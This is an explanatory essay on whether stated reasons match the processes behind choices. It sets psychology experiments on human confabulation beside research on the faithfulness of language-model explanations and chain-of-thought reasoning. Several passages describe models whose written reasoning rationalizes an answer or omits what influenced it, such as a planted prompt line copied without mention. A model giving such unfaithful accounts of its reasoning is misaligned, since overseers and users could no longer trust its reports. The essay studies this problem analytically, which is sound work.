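# Human reason-giving as a precedent for judging the reasoning of language models

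## Stated reasons, causes and faithfulness

People explain their choices by giving reasons. Since at least the 1970s, psychologists have tested how well those reasons match what produced the choices, and philosophers have argued about what would count as a match. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now produce reasons in similar sentences, and the researchers who study them have borrowed much of their vocabulary from psychology and philosophy. Comparing human reasons with those of models is difficult because the word "reason" can refer to several different things.

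Suppose a recruiter has two applicants for one post whose files differ in detail but who are, on balance, equally qualified. She picks the applicant listed first, and when a colleague asks why, she says "more relevant experience". A company gives the same two files, in the same order, to a language model. The model's output names the first applicant and gives the same three words as the reason.

We can ask whether a stated reason was a good one, whether it made a difference to the choice, and whether it described the process that led to the choice. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the other two.

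The colleague can judge whether the reason was good using only the files and some idea of what the job requires, without knowing anything about the recruiter's psychology or the model's workings. Experience is relevant to hiring, but when the two applicants are equally qualified, it supports the first one less strongly than the recruiter's tone suggests.

Whether the reason made a difference depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Suppose the colleague had handed over the files in the opposite order, and the recruiter had then picked the other applicant, again for "more relevant experience". Each applicant's experience would have been the same in either order, so the order of the files decided the choice rather than experience.

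A stated reason can name something that affected a decision and still misdescribe how the decision was made. Perhaps the recruiter saw a familiar employer in one file, warmed to the applicant, and was influenced by that liking in everything she read afterwards. Experience would then have affected her choice, since the employer's name was part of it, but "more relevant experience" suggests a comparison she never made.

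### Reasons and causes

A *stated reason* is the consideration that a person or a model cites when explaining a choice. A reason *justifies* a choice if it counts in favour of that choice, whether or not anyone had it in mind. A *justification* shows that such reasons support the choice, whatever produced it. The reason a person *acted on*, which philosophers call her motivating reason, is the consideration in light of which she chose. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), an essay on the duty to explain AI systems, allows explanations to cite either motivating or justifying reasons. The *cause* of a choice is whatever brought it about, which may be something nobody would call a reason, such as hunger, habit or a name at the top of a page.

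An *operative reason* is a consideration that made a difference to the choice, whether or not the chooser cites it. The reason someone acted on is normally operative, but philosophers dispute whether it has to be.

These distinctions matter because "why?" is ambiguous. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) points out that people who ask it about a decision often want a justification as well as a causal explanation. The recruiter's colleague may want to know whether the hire is defensible, or what went on in her head. Her three words could satisfy him that the hire is defensible while misleading him about how she made the decision.

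### Lying, confabulation, rationalization, introspection

Suppose the order of the list did decide the recruiter's choice. When she gives "more relevant experience" as her reason, she could be doing different things, depending on what she knows and what she bases that answer on.

If a recruiter knows that she took the first name to save time, and wants her colleague to think otherwise, she is lying. She is *confabulating* if she sincerely gives an explanation without realising that it rests on no knowledge of how she chose. Neuropsychologists use the word for patients with certain brain lesions who explain their own behaviour fluently but wrongly. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) stresses that these patients are not lying, because they believe their explanations. The article also calls the explanations simply false, but a confabulated explanation can be true by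 luck. A recruiter who happens to give the true reason is still confabulating if she would have given the same explanation whatever had caused her choice.

*Post-hoc rationalization* means constructing reasons to support a choice already made by other means. The term describes the order of events, whether or not the person is sincere, so a liar and a confabulator can both be rationalizing. Rationalizing is not always a fault. For example, a lawyer who assembles the best case for a verdict that a court has already given makes no claim about how the judges reached it.

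*Introspection* is a report about one's own mental or internal states that draws on access to those states, and not only on inference from behaviour. A correct report does not prove that introspection took place. Knowing that recruiters care about experience, the recruiter could infer that it swayed her, and her colleague could infer the same about her. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) raises this difficulty for models, because their accurate reports about themselves might come from direct knowledge of their internal operations or from common-sense inference. Introspection would differ from such inference by drawing on *privileged access*, meaning information about one's own choice process that an informed observer lacks. Researchers look for it with an *observer test*, which compares the chooser's account with that of an outsider who saw the same choices.

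Most of these words are awkward to apply to a model because they assume a mind. Lying and confabulating, for example, both require beliefs. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe how readily people attribute beliefs to systems. A user who sees a translation system always render "doctor" with masculine forms may credit it with believing that all doctors are men, though the system has no explicit beliefs. *Coherent Without Grounding* therefore claims only that language models show a "structural analog" of confabulation. Introspection is easier to apply to models. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) requires a causal connection between a model's internal states and the content of its self-report, but does not require consciousness. Without that connection, a model's report about itself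 may only mimic the way people talk about themselves.

### How a language model produces a reason

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue. Its developers adjust a very large number of internal values until it predicts well on a huge amount of text, mostly written by people. Further training makes it follow instructions and answer users. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or fragment of a word, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this with the longer text. Each word can therefore influence only the words that come after it.

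A *chain of thought* is reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A user can ask for one ("think step by step"), and developers train some models to write one every time. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm. The typical response states Pythagoras' theorem, works out that the third side is 13 cm, adds up the sides and ends with 30 cm. The written "13" is part of the model's input when it computes the total, so the total can depend on it.

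An explanation that the user requests after the answer cannot have influenced that answer. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*, call this order predict-then-explain and the reverse explain-then-predict. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) expresses the same contrast in symbols. With *y* for the answer, ε for the explanation and ⊕ for joining two texts, a chain of thought gives the output ε ⊕ *y* and a later explanation gives *y* ⊕ ε. The model in the hiring case named the applicant and then gave the reason, so its output had the form *y* ⊕ ε, and the words "more relevant experience" cannot have influenced the pick. If it had compared the files in writing first, those words might have influenced the pick, but not necessarily, because a prompt can fix the answer before the model writes any reasoning.

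### Two kinds of faithfulness

Researchers judge such explanations by their *faithfulness*. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, a definition that much later work adopts. They contrast faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing people find the explanation. An explanation can easily have one without the other. "More relevant experience," for example, is a highly plausible explanation for a hiring decision, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges cannot measure faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

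The word "faithfulness" is now used for two properties. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) separates studies of whether the answer depends on the reasoning text from studies of whether the text discloses what influenced the answer.

*Causal faithfulness* is the degree to which the answer depends on the reasoning text written before it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) represents this dependence as a path from the prompt P through the chain of thought C to the answer A, and contrasts it with a direct path from P to A. If altering C changes A, the answer depended at least partly on the text. If the model answers directly from P, the text is post-hoc rationalization, even though it comes before the answer. An explanation written after the answer has no causal faithfulness by definition.

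*Explanatory faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation, given before or after the answer, reflects how the model reached that answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures this with two scores for each concept in a question, such as the applicants' experience or the order of the list. One score is the concept's actual causal effect on the answer, and the other is the effect that the model's explanations imply. Faithfulness is how closely the two sets of scores align. In the hiring case, experience would have a high implied effect and a low actual effect, and list order would have the reverse. *Walk the Talk?* calls this measure "causal concept faithfulness", which is confusing because the measure does not test whether the answer depends on the explanation's text.

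Disclosure alone is not enough, because an explanation that copied out both files would omit nothing, yet it would not show which details mattered. Siegel and colleagues describe this loophole in an earlier test that penalised only omissions. They prefer measures that reward a model for mentioning influential factors more often than uninfluential ones.

Either kind of faithfulness can occur without the other. Suppose the model compares the two files in writing before it answers, and the order of the list biases the comparison, making the first applicant's past jobs sound closer to the post. Reversing the comparison would reverse the answer, so the text is causally faithful, but it doesn't mention the effect of the order. Now suppose the text does mention an advantage from being listed first, but the prompt had already fixed the answer. The disclosure is true, but deleting the text would not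 change the answer. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) report both patterns in real models in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*. They planted a suggested answer in the prompt and checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it.

Barez and colleagues require both properties and more: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. Their triangle example shows how a chain can fail. If someone plants the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" in the prompt, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from. Barez and colleagues concede that a model can itself reason incorrectly, and they call soundness "not a strict requirement", but shortly afterwards they declare all four conditions jointly necessary. Whether the reasoning was good is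 better kept as a separate question, as it was for the recruiter.

### One process or several

Asking whether an explanation reflects *the* process behind a choice relies on the *single-process assumption*, that each choice has exactly one process behind it for an explanation to match. But the recruiter may have leaned towards the first name, liked the familiar employer and weighed the experience all at once, with any two of these enough to settle the choice. It is then unclear which of them a faithful account would have to name. Barez and colleagues suggest that something similar happens in models. Asked for the square root of 144, a model might recall a memorised fact, run a calculation and match the problem to others like it, all in parallel. If a researcher deletes the written step "144 = 12 × 12" and the answer stays 12, the step may have played no part in the original answer, or another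 process may have made up for its removal.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that many published tests of faithfulness rely on a related assumption, which they call the model assumption. It holds that any two models agree in all their predictions "if and only if they use the same reasoning process". Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when their decisions are the same. Jacovi and Goldberg were spelling out what other researchers had assumed, and they left its validity for later discussion.

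The assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason the same way is hard to believe as it stands. One pupil can multiply from memory and another by repeated addition, and both will get the same answer to every sum in the book. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) also object, in *From Plausible to Actionable*, that one language model can give different outputs to the same input on different runs. This counts against the assumption only if the model reasoned the same way on each run. A model that picks different words early in its chain of thought may well go on to reason differently, and its different outputs would then be consistent with the assumption.

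Testers have a practical motive for such an assumption, since most of them see only inputs and outputs. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, conclude that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another. Such consistency is necessary for faithfulness but does not establish it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies, so a strict search will always find some input on which it departs from the process it explains. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful.

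### Excuse and warning

How faithful is enough? People are the obvious yardstick, and writers on AI use them in two opposite ways.

Some use the flaws in human explanations to excuse models. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) remarks that a demand for full transparency seems to hold AI to a higher standard than other decision makers. *Non-Asimov Explanations Regulating AI through Transparency* (2021) goes further, claiming that lawyers and regulators instinctively accept human explanations and reject those for AI systems, though the two are often much alike and the certainty of the human ones is false. On this view, a company that trusts its recruiter's three words has no grounds for rejecting the model's. The weak point is the claim that people accept rationalizations from one another. According to *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018), people generally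 do not consider rationalizations adequate explanations. The recruiter's colleague may be unsatisfied with her answer but let it pass because he cannot check it.

Others use the human case as a warning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments, reviewed by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in 1977, in which people gave plausible but inaccurate explanations of their own behaviour. They caution that a chain of thought may likewise justify an answer without revealing how the model reached it. They also reject the human case as an excuse for models, partly because researchers can inspect a model's internals in a way that nobody is allowed to inspect a person's thoughts. Siegel and colleagues note that models learn to explain themselves partly by imitating explanations that people wrote, such as a recruiter's "more relevant experience". If models and people solve a task differently,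 a good imitation may reveal little about the model.

If people turn out to be good at reporting why they made their choices, the excuse fails, and so does the warning that Barez and colleagues take from psychology. The worry about imitation would remain, because a model could copy an accurate human explanation word for word and still have reached its answer in some other way.

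## The view that people construct their reasons after choosing

On this view, people confabulate when they explain a choice: they work out what would usually lead someone to choose that way and give that as their reason, rather than reporting how they chose. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic statement of the view. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier experiments, ran several of their own, and argued that people overlook things that influenced them and cite things that did not. They also found that outsiders who heard only a description of a situation gave much the same accounts as the people who had been in it. Both groups were therefore probably relying on the same thing, which Nisbett and Wilson took to be shared beliefs about what causes what.

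### Influences people overlook

Nisbett and Wilson's most famous study began when they tried and failed to manipulate the smell of clothes on display and noticed an effect of position instead. In what looked like a consumer survey, interviewers showed 52 passers-by four identical pairs of nylon stockings, asked which was the best quality, and then asked why. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

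Because the stockings were identical, anyone who said one pair had a better knit was wrong about the stockings, whatever had led to the choice. It is harder to tell whose choices were influenced by position. Some people would have picked the pair on the far right even if position had made no difference, and their denials would have been true. The study shows that position influenced some of the 52 people and that none of them said so, but it doesn't show how many of the denials were false. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that some people may have denied the influence to avoid looking foolish.

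In an experiment published in 1931, the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie the ends together, but the cords were too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The room contained poles, clamps, pliers and extension cords. People quickly found three solutions, such as lengthening one cord, and Maier kept asking for another. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it on its way back.

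When asked how they had thought of this, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me." One of them, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. Under persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned Maier's hint, the swinging cord. Maier had also tried a useless hint, twirling a weight on a cord. Everyone who saw the useless hint before the real one said it had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had. Nisbett and Wilson infer that even the people who named the real hint may have been guessing.

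Maier's experiment is good evidence that people can miss what helped them, but it is weaker evidence that they invent reasons. A subject who said "It just dawned on me" was admitting to having no reason rather than inventing one. The puzzle was also spatial, and Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may find spatial thinking especially hard to put into words.

They therefore had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later asked them to name a detergent. The students were more likely to say "Tide" if they had memorised that pair. Across eight such cues, memorising the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as the reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that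 they liked the box.

The students were wrong to leave out the cue, but their explanations may not have been as bad as they look. If 10% of students would have said "Tide" without the cue, then about half of those who said it after the cue would have said it anyway, and their mother's choice of detergent may well have been the reason. For the others, the cue and the familiar box may both have been necessary. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right that something else mattered more than the factor under study.

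When the experimenters asked directly about the cues, about a third of the students said the words had probably had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson divided the number who reported an influence by an estimate of the number who had been influenced, and the ratio ranged from 0 to 244% depending on the word. For some words nobody reported an influence, and for others far more people reported one than could have experienced it.

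People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students a filmed interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half the students saw him being warm and enthusiastic, and half saw him being rigid and distrustful. His accent, appearance and mannerisms were essentially the same in both films, but most students found them attractive in the warm version and irritating in the cold one. Students who saw the cold version insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them dislike him, when in fact their dislike had affected how they judged his accent and mannerisms. The recruiter who favoured an applicant because of a familiar employer, and then found that applicant's experience more relevant, would be making a similar mistake.

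### Influences people invent

Nisbett and Wilson also found people citing factors that seemed to have no effect. In one study, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage describing the baby's messy crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the passage said it had increased the scene's impact.

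In another study, students watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% of them said it had lowered at least one rating. When the picture was out of focus instead, the blur also had no detectable effect, but only 27% said it had lowered a rating. Nisbett and Wilson call this result their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy.

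The evidence that people invent influences is less secure than the evidence that they overlook real ones. The average rating can stay the same when a noise lowers some people's ratings and raises others', so a student who blamed the saw might have been right about herself. The experimenter had also apologised for the noise before asking about it, which may have suggested that a polite or sensible person would say it had mattered. Psychologists call cues to what an experimenter expects *demand characteristics*. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) argues that Nisbett and Wilson's data don't hold up when analysed for such cues, and that their review of earlier research was selective.

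Nisbett and Wilson say that the participants in their studies were "virtually never accurate", but they admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Those situations are not a fair sample of everyday choices, so the studies don't show how often people make these mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports. Most of the factors they expected to matter made no difference, and many of those they expected to have no effect turned out to matter. This makes the participants' errors easier to excuse.

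### Outsiders who give the same account

Mistakes alone would not show that people lack privileged access, because a person might consult a real but faulty memory of how she chose. Nisbett and Wilson therefore rely on the observer test. Their main example, a study by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, closely resembles the recruiter's situation.

Nisbett and Bellows had women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a counsellor at a crisis centre. They varied five factors: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, said she had superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was, then said how each factor had influenced each judgment. Other women, who never saw a file, estimated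 the influence of each factor from a one-line description.

Nisbett and Bellows worked out the true effect of each detail by comparing the judgments of women whose files contained it with those of women whose files did not. They then correlated the three sets of results. A correlation of 1 means two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports compared with outsiders' estimates | Readers' reports compared with true effects |
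|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |

The readers were right about what had influenced their judgment of the applicant's intelligence but wrong about what had influenced their other judgments. The outsiders agreed with them throughout and were just as accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of .98. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's.

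Nisbett and Wilson illustrate their theory with someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He has probably asked himself why people in general enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies weren't there. He knows who was there, which an outsider may not, but he has no special access to how the guests affected his mood. On this account, people will be right whenever the real influence is both noticeable and plausible. If a stranger has just hit someone, she can correctly say why she dislikes him. Stockbrokers and clinical psychologists can say, to some extent, how they weigh evidence, which Nisbett and Wilson attribute to training. A recruiter whose rulebook put experience first could be right in the same way, by remembering the rulebook.

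The readers and the outsiders could have agreed because the readers knew how they had judged intelligence and the outsiders guessed well. Their shared mistakes are better evidence that both groups reached their answers in the same way. If the readers had been drawing on their own memories of judging, it would be odd for them to make the same mistakes as people without those memories.

### What the critics found

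In 1978 the psychologists Smith and Miller published a reply to Nisbett and Wilson. They objected that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position in a form that no evidence could refute, and had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly cannot report. They also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed the job-application data, they found what they called clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes.

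The correlations in the table are weak evidence for such a large conclusion. Each one compares only five pairs of averages, one pair for each detail in the file, so a single unusual value can change it a great deal. The averages also don't show whether the women most affected by the spilled coffee also reported the most influence. Nobody could have measured this, because each woman read only one version of the file.

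The same design raises a problem about causes. Smith and Miller complain that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that prevents participants from observing it. In the job-application study, the "true effect" of the spilled coffee is a difference between groups of readers, and no reader saw the other group. Nihm, in *Self-reports on mental processes*, similarly objects to treating people's failure to identify the variable an experimenter manipulated as evidence that they don't understand their own behaviour. A reader might know that she thought less of the applicant for seeming clumsy, but not know how the average reader would have felt without the coffee.

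This objection has limits, because the readers were asked how a detail had influenced their own judgment, not how it had influenced the group on average. The question about their own judgment has a counterfactual answer, even if it is hard to know. If people cannot know such answers, the critics have explained why people's causal claims fail, but they have not shown that the claims are reliable.

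*How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) quotes the psychologist Peter White's 1987 judgment that the original proposal was "at present untestable". White argued that nobody can assume a simple relationship between introspective access and accuracy, because even a person with access might forget what she noticed or describe it badly. He also doubted that anyone had drawn a workable line between a mental process and its product.

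White's attempt to refute the theory with data was less successful. He had proposed that people report more accurately when they remember the mental events between a stimulus and their response, but *A constructive replication of White's alleged refutation of Nisbett and Wilson* (1987) reanalysed his results and found no evidence for this. The idea of the observer test survived, but the experiments of this period did not settle whether people have privileged access, or how much.

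*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that the stockings study never tested introspection of decision-making. According to the article, sceptics have confused the psychological causes of a process with the process itself. They have also confused introspection with reasoning and with looking back on a decision. The position of the stockings may have caused people's choices without being part of what went on in their minds as they chose.

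Nisbett and Wilson guess that the position effect arose because people followed a shopper's habit of holding off on the garments they saw first in favour of those they saw later. Someone who did this might have been fully aware of examining each pair, finding little difference between them and settling on the last. She would have known how she chose without knowing that a different order would have led her to choose a different pair. If she had said "I'd looked at all of them, and this one seemed fine", she would have described the process quite well.

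The argument defends introspection well, but it does much less to defend stated reasons. People who praised the knit were saying that it made the difference to their choice, not describing a process of looking and settling. The stocking study therefore still counts against the explanatory faithfulness of their reasons.

According to the encyclopaedia article *Introspection illusion*, Wilson admitted in 2002 that the claims of 1977 had been too far-reaching. But in *Self-Knowledge* (2004), Wilson and Dunn still maintain that much of the mind is inaccessible however hard people introspect, because of how the mind is built rather than because people repress what they dislike. They cite experiments in which joggers described a hill as steeper after a long run but could still match its slope accurately by tilting a board. These experiments tested perception, though, and choosing between job applicants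 may involve far more conscious thought than judging a slope. To find out how often people misreport such choices, researchers would need to study choices that they hadn't picked because they tend to mislead people, as Adam Morris and colleagues attempted to do in work published in 2025.

### Split brains and the interpreter

Vivid evidence that people construct their reasons after choosing comes from neurology. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of fibres joining the two halves of the brain. Each half receives what the eyes see on the opposite side, and in most people the left half controls speech. Researchers can therefore try to show a picture to only one half of the brain by flashing it on one side of the patient's field of view.

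In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S., whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. They showed a chicken's claw only to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene only to his right, then asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand, controlled by the left hemisphere, chose a chicken, and his left hand chose a shovel. When they asked why, he replied that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga later proposed that a system in the left hemisphere, which he called "the interpreter", explains behaviour without having access to its causes.

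Here the experimenters knew what had probably prompted the choice, because they had supplied it. They also had grounds for thinking that the part of the brain that produced the patient's speech had never seen the snow. The patient immediately gave a plausible reason for pointing at a shovel, rather than saying that he had no idea why he had done it.

Later experiments have cast doubt on the idea that the two halves of a split brain are completely separate. In 2017 Yair Pinto and colleagues reported that two split-brain patients could say whether and where an object had appeared anywhere in their field of view, whether they answered in words or with either hand. The patients could not compare objects on opposite sides, so some visual processing was still divided, and researchers disagree about how they managed the other tasks. If information about the snow can reach the speaking half, the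 standard interpretation can no longer cleanly separate the half that had this information from the half that made up an explanation. But if the patient did know about the snow, the explanation about the chicken shed would be even harder to justify.

The case shows that a human brain can produce a fluent reason without access to the likely cause. It provides almost no evidence of how often healthy people do so, because the patients are few, had serious epilepsy before surgery, and lack a brain connection that other people use constantly. Johansson and colleagues note another difficulty with such clinical cases. Patients' explanations often stand out because they are so disconnected from everyday reality, whereas the confabulations that Nisbett and Wilson suspected in ordinary people would sound reasonable.

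### Choice blindness

To study ordinary confabulation, researchers need explanations that they know are ungrounded. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and two colleagues found a way to produce them. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they also asked people to explain their choice, and on some of those they first used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph as though it were the chosen one.

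People noticed about 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% when the researchers also counted swaps that came to light in interviews afterwards. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. People who missed a swap explained a choice they had never made. Independent raters compared these explanations with explanations of real choices and found no differences in how emotional, specific or certain they were.

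Johansson and colleagues then analyzed what people said more closely. Eighty participants each chose one face from each of 15 pairs, with four seconds for each choice, and explained six of their choices. Three of the six involved a swap, and participants detected 27.5% of the swaps. The researchers compared 163 explanations of swapped choices with 228 explanations of real ones, by counting words and using a computational method that groups texts by their patterns of word use. They again found very few differences. One person, looking at a face they had rejected, said "I like big eyes".

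In the stocking study, Nisbett and Wilson could show only that position had swayed a group, but Johansson and colleagues know which individuals are defending a choice they didn't make. A participant who cites a feature found only in the rejected face can't be giving the real reason for picking the other one. Other explanations could still be true by luck, for example if a participant cites big eyes and both faces had them.

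The implications for ordinary explanations are less clear. If people knew why they chose, one might expect their explanations of real choices to differ from their explanations of choices they did not make, perhaps by containing more detail. The similarity therefore lends some support to the idea that people construct both in the same way. But a person could remember why she chose one face and, when handed another with apparent proof that she had picked it, trust the experimenter over her memory and do her best to answer. Her answer would then show how she copes with misleading evidence, and would be little guide to how she explains her choices without it. Jonathan Evans and Peter Wason had seen something similar in the 1970s, when people confidently justified whatever solution to a logic puzzle the experimenters gave them.

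The proportion of missed swaps measures how often people fail to notice a trick that almost never happens outside a laboratory, after a quick choice between strangers' faces that they had no reason to care about. It is not an error rate for human explanation. People are better at noticing when they care more. Hall and colleagues later used a trick questionnaire that reversed people's answers to moral questions. Wu (2026) reports in *Aligning to Illusions* that people detected between a third and a half of the reversals at the time. Many people still defended the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

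A reason that people construct after a choice, and that played no part in it, may also become a real reason for a later choice. Wu cites experiments in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and others in which secretly reversing people's political answers changed how they intended to vote.

### People rating AI answers

Developers often pay people to compare pairs of answers from a language model and say which is better, then use the results to train the model further. Wu, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, applied the method to a task of this kind with 50 people recruited online. After each choice, Wu asked participants to justify it on a new page. The page usually displayed the answer they had selected, but on a fifth of the trials, four per person, it displayed the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it.

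Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 participants missed all four of theirs. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of an association with the planet Venus. The page instead showed a rival answer, which confusedly described Lucifer as a planet and the brightest object in the sky after the sun and moon. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and repeated the claim about brightness.

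Some people who stayed silent had some awareness of the swaps. A questionnaire at the end raised the number of people with such awareness to 20, including nine who had reported no swaps during the task. Wu also mentions recent measurements of pupil size which suggest that some people who appear blind to a swap have registered it covertly. The 91% therefore measures how often people failed to object, and the rate of failing to notice is probably lower.

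The justifications support the same conclusion. Wu sorted them by where their content came from. Some drew on the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case, and some were too vague to trace. Others drew on the participant's original answer, even though the participant had reported nothing wrong. Wu treats these as signs that participants implicitly remembered their original choice.

These cases are hard to explain if people just build reasons to fit whatever is in front of them, because something from the original choice had survived and shaped the explanation. But they don't prove that the participants were introspecting. The participants had just read both answers, and remembering what an answer said is different from remembering why one preferred it. A person might recall the passage about Venus and infer, as an outsider could, that it was probably what she had liked.

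Wu's conditions also made the swaps easy to miss. The justification page did not show the two answers side by side or label them A and B. Participants' preferences matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Many of their choices may have been close calls between two mediocre answers. People can be poor at defending such choices and still know quite well why they made major decisions, such as taking a job or leaving a marriage.

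### Judgments that outlast their reasons

People in choice blindness experiments give reasons for choices they did not make, whereas the psychologist Jonathan Haidt drew attention to people who run out of reasons for their moral judgments. In his *social intuitionist model*, moral judgments usually come from fast, automatic evaluations, and conscious reasoning mostly supplies justifications afterwards.

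In a study from 2000, Haidt and two colleagues told students about a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, who sleep together once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. In the story, they enjoy it and it does them no harm. Most students said it was wrong. When students mentioned the risk of a disabled child or emotional damage, the interviewer reminded them that Julie and Mark had used contraception and suffered no harm. Many gave up one reason after another but kept their judgment, and some ended by saying they couldn't explain it but just knew it was wrong. Haidt and his colleagues called this *moral dumbfounding*.

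Edward Royzman and colleagues argued in 2015 that a person's reasons may have produced a judgment even if the judgment survives the loss of all of them. A student who is told that the incest in the story did no harm may reasonably doubt it, or may think that the couple took an unacceptable risk even if they were lucky. Others may hold that incest is wrong in itself, which is a reason, though an interviewer looking for harm may not accept it as one. When Royzman and colleagues excluded participants who endorsed reasons of either sort, very little dumbfounding remained.

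Cillian McHugh and colleagues replied with new experiments. In 2017 they found that some people still said outright that they had no reasons for a judgment they continued to hold. In 2020 they challenged Royzman's method of excluding people, arguing that agreeing with a reason offered by a questionnaire is poor evidence that the judgment rested on it. They asked participants to give reasons in their own words before seeing any list, and checked whether participants applied the same principle to other cases. Few people stated a harm-based reason, endorsed it and applied it consistently, and dumbfounding reappeared under these stricter criteria for exclusion.

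This exchange weakens the original demonstration without overturning it. Some of the people counted as dumbfounded in Haidt's interviews probably had a good reason that the story did not rule out. McHugh's results suggest that others adopted a reason only after someone suggested it. The rate of dumbfounding depends heavily on which answers a researcher counts as reasons. The stories are also unusual, because they were designed to remove the considerations that people would normally cite.

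A person can sincerely act on a principle in one case and forget it in the next, so inconsistency is not conclusive either. Checking for consistency is still a better test than asking people whether they agree with a reason. A recruiter who says that experience decided her choice will almost certainly agree that experience matters if asked. A more informative test is whether she also prefers the more experienced applicant when that applicant's file is at the bottom of the pile.

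## The view that people often know how they chose

On this view, people can report a good deal about how they choose, as long as someone asks them soon enough about things they were focusing on. Its defenders accept that people made most of the mistakes Nisbett and Wilson recorded, but deny that those mistakes are typical.

### Thinking aloud and answering "why?"

In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), the psychologists Ericsson and Simon tried to work out from the structure of memory which of people's reports about their own thinking deserve trust. Short-term memory holds the few things a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. Long-term memory holds far more, but searching it is slow and sometimes produces the wrong thing. Ericsson and Simon argued that people can report what is in short-term memory now, or what was there earlier if they can still retrieve it, and that anything else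 people say about their thinking is inference.

Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in her head has to hold 315 (7 times 45) in mind while she works out the rest, so she can report that step. If she adds 3 and 4, she remembers that the answer is 7 and has no steps to report. As a skill becomes automatic with practice, its intermediate steps stop passing through short-term memory, so an expert may have less to say than a novice about how she does it.

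Ericsson and Simon therefore recommend asking people to *think aloud*, which means speaking their thoughts as they work. Psychologists call a record of this speech a protocol, and the study of such records *protocol analysis*. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of speech according to how much extra work it takes:

- At Level 1, people say words that are already in their minds, such as the numbers in a sum.
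- At Level 2, they first have to put something into words, such as a mental picture of a puzzle piece.
- At Level 3, they have to select thoughts of a particular kind, or work out something they were not attending to.

Requests for reasons often fall into Level 3, because people don't normally attend to their reasons while they act. The recruiter's colleague makes such a request when he asks her why she chose the first applicant. If she had thought aloud as she read, she might have said "six years in payroll, oh, she worked at my old firm, she sounds good". That remark includes the familiar employer, which her explanation leaves out, although the remark doesn't itself explain her choice.

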